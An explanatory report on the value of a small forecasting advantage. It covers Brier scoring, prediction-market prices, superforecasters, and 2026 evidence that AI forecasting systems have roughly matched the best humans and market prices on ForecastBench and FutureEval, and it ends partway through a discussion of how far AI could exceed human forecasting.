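# What a small forecasting advantage is worth in competitive contests

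## What a forecasting edge is and how it is measured

A forecasting edge is the amount by which one party's probabilities are more accurate than those its rivals or a market act on. Professional bettors and hedge funds make money from such edges, intelligence agencies pay for research into them, and psychologists have run large tournaments to measure them since 2011. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. This report is about how much a small group could win if it alone had a system that predicted somewhat better than the best humans.

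The answer depends partly on what the group predicts. Some events, such as a hurricane's track or next month's inflation figure, turn out the same way whoever forecasts them. But a rival who suspects that someone is predicting his moves can change his plans. Political outcomes (elections, votes in a legislature, resignations) fall somewhere in between, since the people who forecast them can often also try to influence them.

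The value of a forecasting edge depends on several steps between the forecast and the gain. A group's probabilities must be more accurate than its rivals', and the difference must be large enough to change a decision. The changed decision must then alter the result of a contest that also depends on money, force and luck. Finally, the small gains must accumulate over many occasions before the rivals catch up. Accuracy is the first of these steps and has the most established measure.

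### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives the chance of a particular answer to a question that will have a definite answer, such as a 70% chance that the central bank cuts interest rates in March. If the bank leaves rates alone, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Only a long record can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on.

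The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, the paper behind the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of the same name, define it for a yes-or-no question as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaging over questions gives the forecaster's score. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, and three questions:

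| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the central bank cut rates in March? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Does the minister resign by June? | No (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Does the ceasefire last until July? | No (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.137 | | 0.143 |

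Ana leads by less than 0.01. If the ceasefire had lasted, her score would have been 0.070 and Ben's would still have been 0.143, so a single event changes the gap between them by a factor of ten. Gaps between good forecasters are often around 0.02, and it takes hundreds of questions to tell a gap of that size from luck.

A good forecaster needs more than calibration. If a class of events happens 30% of the time, someone who says 30% on every question is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster, who can sort the events into two equal groups with rates of 10% and 50% and forecasts those rates, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.17. Statisticians say her forecasts are sharper, meaning that they are closer to 0% or 100% on the whole. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe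 the aim of forecasting as making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. They also show that the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly what she believes, without exaggerating or hedging.

Comparisons of scores are most likely to mislead when forecasters answered different questions. A score of 0.10 on hard questions may reflect more skill than 0.05 on easy ones, and Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison only between forecasters who answered the same set. ForecastBench cannot always meet that condition, because new AI systems arrive long after the humans gave their answers. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how the benchmark adjusts scores to reduce the penalty for errors on hard questions and the credit for success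 on easy ones. ForecastBench now also publishes its results as a Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Scores in older papers can also mislead, because the tournaments described below added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.

### The best human forecasters

Those tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting geopolitical events, from leadership changes to pandemics. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, present such contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. Their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year by a wide margin. Mellers,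 Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events.

At the end of each year the project picked out the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year. They did not, and Mellers and colleagues say that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. This is strong evidence of skill, but some of the lasting accuracy may have come from working in elite teams, since the project's experiments had already shown that teams beat individuals.

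The project's researchers also found that rounding the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. Across many questions, differences as small as that between 60% and 63% carried information.

Later comparisons usually use the pooled judgment of such people as the human benchmark. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. Pooling cancels many individual errors, so the median is harder for a system to beat than a typical member of the group.

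### How a market produces a probability

The other benchmark is the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on an event. In the simplest case, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 55 cents, someone who believes the event has a 60% chance expects to gain five cents by buying, and someone who believes it has a 50% chance expects to gain five cents by selling. Their trades push the price up or down until buying and selling balance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, treat the resulting price as the market's probability for the event, assuming that traders are neutral towards the modest risks involved.

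In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), the economist Charles Manski objected that little theory supports this reading. He considered risk-neutral traders with different beliefs, who stake all they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer's dollar pays for three contracts, while a seller's dollar covers only one and a half, because the seller could lose 67 cents on each. The market therefore balances when there are twice as many sellers as buyers. The price shows only that a third of the traders put the chance above 33%, and their average belief could be quite different.

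Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski with a model of more cautious traders, who bet more the further the price is from their belief and nothing when the two agree. In the simplest version, the price equals the traders' average belief, or a wealth-weighted average if richer traders think differently. With other plausible attitudes to risk and a moderate spread of beliefs, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief, though the gap grows for very likely and very unlikely events. This answers most of Manski's objection in practice, but it does not show that the average belief is right.

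Real market prices are accurate enough to be a demanding benchmark on average, but known biases make them a weaker one in some cases. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange, and found that prices were informative and grew more accurate as markets neared their close. They also found the favourite–longshot bias long known from racetracks, in which cheap contracts on unlikely events win far less often than their buyers need to break even. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket, reports that calibration also varies with the subject, the time left to run and the size of the trade.

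### An edge is relative

In a contest, a forecaster's edge is the part of their accuracy that the other side lacks. A better rain forecast can help every farmer in a valley bring in more of the harvest, but an improvement shared by all competitors gives none of them an advantage. A trader whose probability is 80% when the price is 80 cents has no reason to trade, even if the 80% is well founded. On a scale where lower scores are better, a forecaster who scores 0.20 on hard questions where the price scores 0.22 has an edge, while one who matches the price's score of 0.05 on easy questions has none.

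*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a recalculation of ForecastBench's scores, applies this to the benchmark's "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The forecasters saw a recent price or crowd forecast for each question, so anyone could earn a respectable score by copying it and adding nothing. On the 57 market questions that the superforecasters answered and that have since resolved, they scored 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The gap of 0.017 is the best available figure for how much the best humans can improve on a price they have seen.

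The figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354, which only just excludes zero. Dominus tested 527 forecasters at once, and the superforecasters' lead is not statistically significant after the standard correction for so many tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected result is fair because others had singled out the superforecasters beforehand. Not everyone on these sites stakes money, so the gap does not translate directly into trading profit.

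A forecaster can match the best humans and still do worse than the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes an AI system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a set of questions from heavily traded markets. A blend of the system's forecasts with the consensus nevertheless beat the consensus alone. The system therefore had an edge despite its worse score, because its forecasts contained information that the traders had missed. Its owner could have used that information, but only by starting from the price and adjusting it.

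### Better judgment and secret facts

A trader can be more accurate than the market by drawing better conclusions from public information or by knowing something that others do not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a 2003 contract that illustrates the second case. It paid out if Admiral John Poindexter, then a senior official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, left his post by the end of August. Early prices implied a chance of about 40%. Then reports appeared citing Pentagon insiders who knew of a coming resignation, and the implied chance jumped to around 80% within minutes, hours before the news became widely known. An insider who bought before those reports would have made a large profit without any skill at forecasting.

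Secret information can give a forecaster a large advantage, but only on a few questions and only until it is published. Good judgment gives a smaller advantage on any one question but can be used again on the next. It may even outweigh secret information. *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (Campbell 2015) quotes a radio story according to which the project's predictions were often better than those of intelligence analysts with classified information. This evidence is second-hand and should carry little weight alone, but the claim is plausible, since an analyst cannot learn from a classified cable how often situations like the one it describes end in war. The same people can also have both advantages, as might staff at an AI company who know its plans and have its best unreleased model. A Brier score cannot separate the two advantages, because it measures only how close the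 probabilities were to the outcomes.

### From a score gap to a difference in probability

A gap of 0.017 means little to someone deciding whether to buy at 55 cents. One line of algebra converts it into a difference between two probabilities, which is more useful.

Let *p* be the better forecaster's probability, and suppose that it is correct: given everything that she and her rival know, the event really does have a chance of *p*. Anyone who answers *r* then has an expected Brier score of

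*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the right probability, and it is part of both forecasters' expected scores. She answers *p*, so nothing is added to hers. Her rival answers *q*, which adds (*p* − *q*)². The gap between their average scores is therefore the average squared difference between their probabilities, and its square root is a typical difference. A gap of 0.017 corresponds to a typical difference of about 13 percentage points. The formula also fits the two calibrated forecasters from the earlier example, whose answers were always 20 points apart and whose scores differed by 0.2², or 0.04.

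Because squaring gives large differences extra weight, the "typical" difference can be larger than the average one. A gap of 0.017 could come from a disagreement of 13 points on every question, or from full agreement on three questions out of four and a disagreement of 26 points on the fourth, which averages only 6.5 points. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The ends of the interval that Dominus reports for the superforecasters, 0.0016 and 0.0354, convert to 4 and 19 points.

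The conversion assumes that *p* is correct, which requires more than calibration. For example, when she says 70% and her rival says 55%, the event must happen 70% of the time, so that his forecast adds no information to hers. If she makes errors of her own, the conversion can be too high or too low. Suppose the true chance is 50% and he says 70%. Whether she says 60% or 40%, the expected gap is 0.03 and the formula gives 17 points, but the two forecasts actually differ by 10 points if she says 60% and by 30 if she says 40%. The assumption is reasonable as an approximation for the superforecasters, since they saw a market price before they answered and could take it into account. It clearly fails for the stand-alone forecasts in *AIA Forecaster*, because the market price reflected information that the system lacked. The right *p* there is the probability obtained by blending the system's forecast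 with the price.

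## How AI forecasters compare with superforecasters and market prices

No published test has shown an AI system forecasting clearly better than the best humans, but the best systems probably caught up during 2026, after trailing by a wide margin as late as mid-2025. AI systems have a weaker record against market prices. Most are less accurate than the price, and the few that may be more accurate have a small and uncertain advantage.

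Most of the evidence comparing AI with human forecasters comes from ForecastBench and from FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which the forecasting platform Metaculus tests AI systems against its professional forecasters. ForecastBench still relies on superforecasters' answers from July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should allow a much more direct comparison.

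### How a forecasting system works

A language model on its own is a mediocre forecaster. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the question. On questions that closed after mid-2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. Newer and more expensive versions did no better than older ones. These scores may overstate the models' skill, because three of the four had training data that ran past the start of the test period and could have included some of the answers.

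Forecasting systems add a research process to a model, using a program that developers call a scaffold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the scaffold takes the model through a long series of prompts and tools. The Cassi AI system that topped ForecastBench in July 2026 first generates sub-questions and search queries. It then retrieves up-to-date information and filters out stale or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

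*AIA Forecaster*, from a laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes a similar system in more detail. Ten copies of a model separately research a question, such as whether a minister will resign by June. Each copy chooses its next search based on what it has already found. For example, a copy that learns of an inquiry from the latest news might then search for when the inquiry will report. The ten can therefore find different evidence and reach quite different probabilities. A supervisor model compares their reasoning, identifies where they disagree and runs further searches to resolve those disagreements, such as looking up how often ministers have survived similar inquiries. If the supervisor reports high confidence in its revised probability, the system uses that figure. Otherwise, it uses the average of the ten.

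The last step is a formula. Language models tend to hedge, so that an event with a true chance of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. The system corrects for this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns a forecast *p* into a new forecast *p′*:

log[*p′*/(1 − *p′*)] = √3 · log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

The formula changes a forecast of 60% to 67%, 80% to 92%, and 20% to 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It makes a forecast worse if the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, so it helps only when the research has usually put forecasts on the right side.

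The report measured the effect of each step on 498 questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench:

| Step | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Having a supervisor resolve disagreements | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

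The complete system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters, a difference well within the range of chance. Nearly all of the final improvement came from a formula that can be applied to human forecasts too. In the report, applying it to the superforecasters' forecasts improved their score, but the system stayed slightly ahead even with the multiplier that gave the superforecasters their best score.

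Because the events had already happened, a search could have turned up an article that gave away the answer. The report estimates that about 1.65% of search results leaked information. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that looked seriously affected raised the score by less than 1%, so leaks probably explain little of the result.

The scaffold's importance has changed over time. Metaculus enters its own simple bots in FutureEval. In each, a model receives a news summary and a single prompt, with instructions to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario for each answer. Bots of this kind reached the top ten in each of the earlier tournaments, and one came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. By November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were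 only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half of which are market questions. A program writes the other half, called dataset questions, from templates and regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. Dataset questions favour machines because it helps to look up a lot of data and work out how often similar things have happened. Market questions more often concern one-off events, and the institute considers them the better test of human-like judgment.

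ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty on market questions by subtracting the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast. For example, if an event happens, a forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 and a market price of 60% has a squared error of 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market price.

This puts answers from 2024 and 2026 on one scale, but it assumes that a given lead over the price takes the same skill in both years. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, checked one way this assumption could fail. Forecasters generally do better against the price when it is close to 50%, so the price is easier to beat on a set with many such questions. Correcting the superforecasters' adjusted score for their mix of questions moved it only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This correction doesn't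 account for changes in the markets themselves. If traders now use AI systems and prices have become more accurate, recent entrants have faced a harder test than the superforecasters did.

In its July 2026 announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute reported testing whether the leading systems were as accurate as the superforecasters on all questions together. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in 14% of comparisons between equally accurate forecasters. None of the tests ruled out equal accuracy, but they did not establish it either, because a real difference can easily go undetected in noisy data.

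On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters' median in a preliminary table. The institute warned that the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. It also acknowledged that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

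The human benchmark also uses fewer forecasts per question than its total of 39 superforecasters suggests. *AIA Forecaster* notes that an average of eight answered each question, and only three answered some questions. A median of eight forecasts cancels fewer individual errors than a median of 39.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, has repeatedly criticised the benchmark. It has a commercial interest in the answer, and "Superforecaster" is its registered trademark, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out. Its main objections, published in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, draw on superforecasters' comments in a survey by the institute. They are that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and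 that with so many AI systems entering, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

The age of the human forecasts is a serious problem, as the institute concedes. The objection about data is weaker now that Cassi's system has also overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. Luck could explain the exact order at the top, but it less convincingly explains why several developers reached about the same level. Good Judgment also points out that the benchmark does not let superforecasters work in teams or update their forecasts, so it may well understate what they could do for a paying client.

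The same survey, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on the benchmark. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. Less than five months later, the institute reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters.

### FutureEval

In FutureEval, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It combined the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, mostly by taking medians. To avoid picking bots that had been lucky on the 99 shared questions, it chose the bot team by performance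 on the questions the Pros did not answer.

The head-to-head score between the teams is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the Pros gave about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 61% where the bots gave 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages for all six comparisons so far:

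| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Were the Pros significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be noise. The 95% interval runs from −28.63 to −11.41 for the second quarter of 2025 and from −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026, so the two are well apart. The spring interval also limits how large a lead either side could have had on this kind of question. At one end, the Pros would have given the outcome about 5% more probability than the bots did, and at the other, the bots would have given it about 2% more than the Pros.

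The summer result is closer to zero but less precise. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, about twice as wide as in spring, and the improvement since spring could easily be chance. On FutureEval, as on ForecastBench, the best systems are therefore near the level of the best humans, but none is clearly above it.

Humans did better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In summer only four did, although Pros still took six of the top ten places. These rankings add up points over all questions, so a bot gets no points for a question it doesn't answer. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.2 points in spring, about as many as the best Pros, but came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. It might have finished much higher if it had answered them all, though its average could also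 have fallen.

The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so their total scores were nearly even. The bots did slightly better than the Pros on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Combining bots' forecasts improved scores only when the bots were good. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. A group that wanted the most accurate forecasts would gain little from pooling every bot on the market.

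### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal competition open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre construction.

Rank in such a contest depends on timing as well as accuracy. Entrants earn points for staying close to the right answer for as long as possible, so they score better if they forecast early and update whenever the news changes. A program can do this at any hour on every question, while most people have jobs and need sleep. This helps a program's rank, but it does not show that the program would give a better probability than a superforecaster on the same question on the same day. The people who enter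 are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Luck also affects the rankings. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that sixteen days before the result, a bot led with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and other bots were fourth and fifth. By the end, an AI had moved into second place and humans held third and fourth. If the top five can change order in two weeks, their exact places are weak evidence of skill. Three AIs finishing in the top five of a field of hundreds is much harder to attribute to luck, and it is good evidence that such systems are now among the strongest participants. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

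Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in what he estimates was less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars for computing and data. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He may have been lucky, but the result suggests that a group with a slightly better scaffold could not count on keeping its lead for long, because anyone with access to the same underlying models can try to build a rival.

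### Do the systems beat the price?

A system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench may still give a trader no advantage over the market, because much of its score may come from the market prices it was shown. In July 2026, Good Judgment replied to the claim that AI had matched superforecasters by pointing to a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts in one anonymous submission near the top of the leaderboard were within half a percentage point of the market price.

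Dominus therefore compared every entry with the market price. Of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. Both counts are corrected for the number of tests, so that at most 5% of the significant results are expected to be false alarms. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the price, but Dominus calculates that luck alone would have produced about two such results if none of the stronger entries had any advantage over the price.

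The count makes the field look somewhat worse than it is. The analysis uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, but entrants saw a price from ten days earlier. Over 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843, so some entrants did worse than the later price because it reflected newer information. Even against the earlier price, about three quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard did no better than if they had copied it. The 527 also include many plain language models without a search tool, which are much weaker than the systems a serious trader would use.

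Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. By the conversion in the previous section, this corresponds to a typical difference of about 15 percentage points from the price, with an interval from 7 to 20 points. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters, who scored −0.0173, is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Dominus exempts Cassi from the correction on the same grounds as the superforecasters, since the institute had already singled out the system in July. This argument is weak because the institute singled Cassi out for ranking above the superforecasters on market questions, and the later analysis drew on many of the same results. Any luck that helped put Cassi at the top is still in the data, so only new questions can show whether its lead is real. The argument works better for the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation in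 other tournaments years before.

Scholarly work supports the general finding about ordinary models but does not confirm the count. *AIA Forecaster* reports the same pattern in ForecastBench's first results, where the best overall AI entry scored 0.109 on market questions and would have done better by repeating the market price, which scored 0.096. Li and colleagues did not compare their models with market prices, so their study cannot settle this. The closest match is *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint covering 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that the information frontier models add to the price has stayed near zero for two years, while superforecasters added far more in the one round that includes them. The preprint and Dominus use the same benchmark, so their agreement is weaker support than a result from new questions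 would be.

The best evidence from outside the benchmark comes from *AIA Forecaster*, which tested its system in three settings:

| Test | Number of questions | System's Brier score | Price's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| Heavily traded markets, spring 2025 | 322 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The system beat the market price on ForecastBench's questions even when it was not given the price, scoring 0.085. The price beat the system on politics, economics and technology markets with more money at stake, presumably because more traders there have a reason to correct errors. Answers could not have leaked in the live test, since nobody knew the outcomes yet, but 64 questions are too few to separate a score of 0.100 from 0.111. The system depended heavily on current information in that test. Without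 search, it scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% to every question.

The heavily traded markets matter most for anyone who hopes to make money. The blend that beat the price there gave about two thirds of the weight to the price and one third to the system's forecast, so a price of 55% and a forecast of 85% produced a blend of 65%. The blend scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone. That difference of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of about 7 percentage points between the blend and the price, roughly half the figure for superforecasters on ForecastBench. The estimate leaves out trading costs, and the true value could be noticeably higher or lower, because the data come from a 2025 system that forecast 322 questions on five dates each, all closing within about seven weeks.

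## How far prediction could improve beyond the best humans

Forecasters' accuracy is limited by irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome's unpredictability that no feasible skill or data would remove. If the best humans are already close to that limit, a group with a better AI system could gain only a small edge over them. Researchers disagree about how close the best humans are, and the gap probably differs between next week's events and next decade's.

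### The limit on every forecaster

Even someone who knows the right probability *p* of an event has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) for it. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over a set of questions is the lowest score any forecaster can expect in the long run.

A forecasting record doesn't show how much better the forecasts could have been. Suppose a panel gives each of a hundred possible coups a 30% chance, and thirty take place. The panel is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where zero is perfect. That would be the best possible score if every coup depended on chance events that nobody could foresee. But the panel would have the same record if the plotters in thirty countries had already won over the army, in which case someone who knew this could have scored zero.

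The possible edge depends on how much of the remaining error a forecaster could remove. On the heavily traded markets in *AIA Forecaster*, the price had a Brier score of 0.111. If none of that error was reducible, nobody could have had an edge over the price. If a quarter of it was reducible, a perfect forecaster's probabilities would typically have differed from the price by about 17 percentage points. If half was reducible, the difference would have been about 24 points.

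### What markets added to simple models

One way to look for the limit is to check whether sophisticated methods do much better than crude ones. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models for more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

Their football model used only home advantage and recent results. Home teams win 58% of games, so the model started with a 58% chance of a home win and added half of the home team's win rate over its last 16 games minus the visitor's. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 and the visitor 8, the home team's chance would be 58% plus 12.5 points, or 70.5%. The film model used the number of screens showing the film and of web searches for it.

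The table gives each method's root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The football errors are in points of the final margin, and the film errors are for the natural logarithm of opening-weekend revenue.

| Method | Football | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every game or film | 14.5 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.65 |

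The markets beat the simple models by 3% in football and 6% for films. In baseball, the two were equal to two decimal places. Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be severe limits to prediction, and that differences of a few per cent rarely matter in politics, policy or business. They accepted that such differences could add up for gamblers and high-speed traders.

The 3% figure understates the market's advantage. Most of the error in football forecasts comes from luck that affects every method equally, so even a large gain in knowledge barely reduces the total. The paper's figures on how well each method separated likely wins from unlikely ones imply a gap in Brier score of about 0.009 between the Las Vegas market and the simple model. That corresponds to a typical difference of about 10 percentage points between their forecasts for a game, which suggests that the market's forecasts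 reflected a good deal of information the model lacked.

Sport is also unusual because leagues try to keep results uncertain. Salary caps and similar rules produce evenly matched teams, which leaves forecasters less to predict. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, against 13.5 for the simple model, so their lead was still small. But even these lopsided games are harder to predict than many political questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

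In his Astral Codex Ten reply to the study, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander calculates that the sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier scale, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13. The larger margin shows that the Metaculus questions were more predictable than football. Easy questions also widen an expert's lead over a constant 50% forecast, so the margin does not show that the professionals have more room to improve.

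The study's main weakness as evidence about a ceiling is that it compares two existing methods only with each other, not with the best possible forecast. It found that adding the teams' identities to the Las Vegas prediction did not improve it, so the prediction was not missing anything that simple. A system that reads every injury report might still have improved it.

### The prediction that AI will stop near the human level

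The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the boldest claim that people are already close to the limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that machines far outperform people at chess because speed matters there, whereas in most real-world tasks it does not. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already near that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

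The 2026 results are consistent with this prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out only a meaningful AI lead, not parity. The best systems now match the best humans, but no test shows them clearly ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, claimed that the evidence was already falsifying the prediction because the Forecasting Research Institute's extrapolation pointed to parity by mid-2027. Parity probably arrived about a year earlier.

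Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of people with good software, but nobody has yet tested this version of their prediction. The superforecasters behind ForecastBench's human score did not work in teams, so an AI could pull well ahead of that score and still not beat such a team. The word "meaningfully" also makes the prediction hard to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, some of which a simple formula can correct.

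A pause at the human level would not prove that humans had reached the limit either. According to the critique, people's accuracy at predicting protein structures had stalled at around 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example shows that experts can be stuck far below what is possible, but it is weak evidence about elections. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas the result of a close election two years away may depend on events that nothing has yet determined.

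Daniel Reeves, one of Goel's co-authors, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but not about AI in general. In the AGI Friday post *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather, and he expects AI to become only slightly better at prediction than the best humans over the next couple of years. But he expects AI to eventually far surpass people at most other things.

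### Alexander's estimate of the ceiling

In August 2026 Alexander tried to estimate how much better than the best human forecasters AI could become. He imagined a prediction market, dominated by excellent forecasters, with a price of 50% on an event that will happen. He used three analogies to guess what probability the best possible AI would give the event on average. Each assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. The scores are on a scale where professional forecasters get 35 and perfection is about 100.

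| Earlier advance | Best possible AI's score | Average probability for events that happen | Typical difference from the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple models to markets, as in Goel's study | 56 | 54% | 14 points |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 65 | 56% | 17 points |
| From human champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% | 24 points |

The last column is not Alexander's, but it follows from his averages if the AI's probabilities are correct. A figure of 54% looks like an edge of four points, but it implies a much larger one. Suppose that the market price is 50% on each of a hundred questions, and that the AI gives 64% to half of them and 36% to the other half. If it is right, 32 events from the first group happen and 18 from the second. Its average forecast for those 50 events is

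(32 × 64% + 18 × 36%) / 50 ≈ 54%,

even though it was 14 points away from the price on every question. In general, a typical difference of *d* gives an average of 0.5 + 2*d*².

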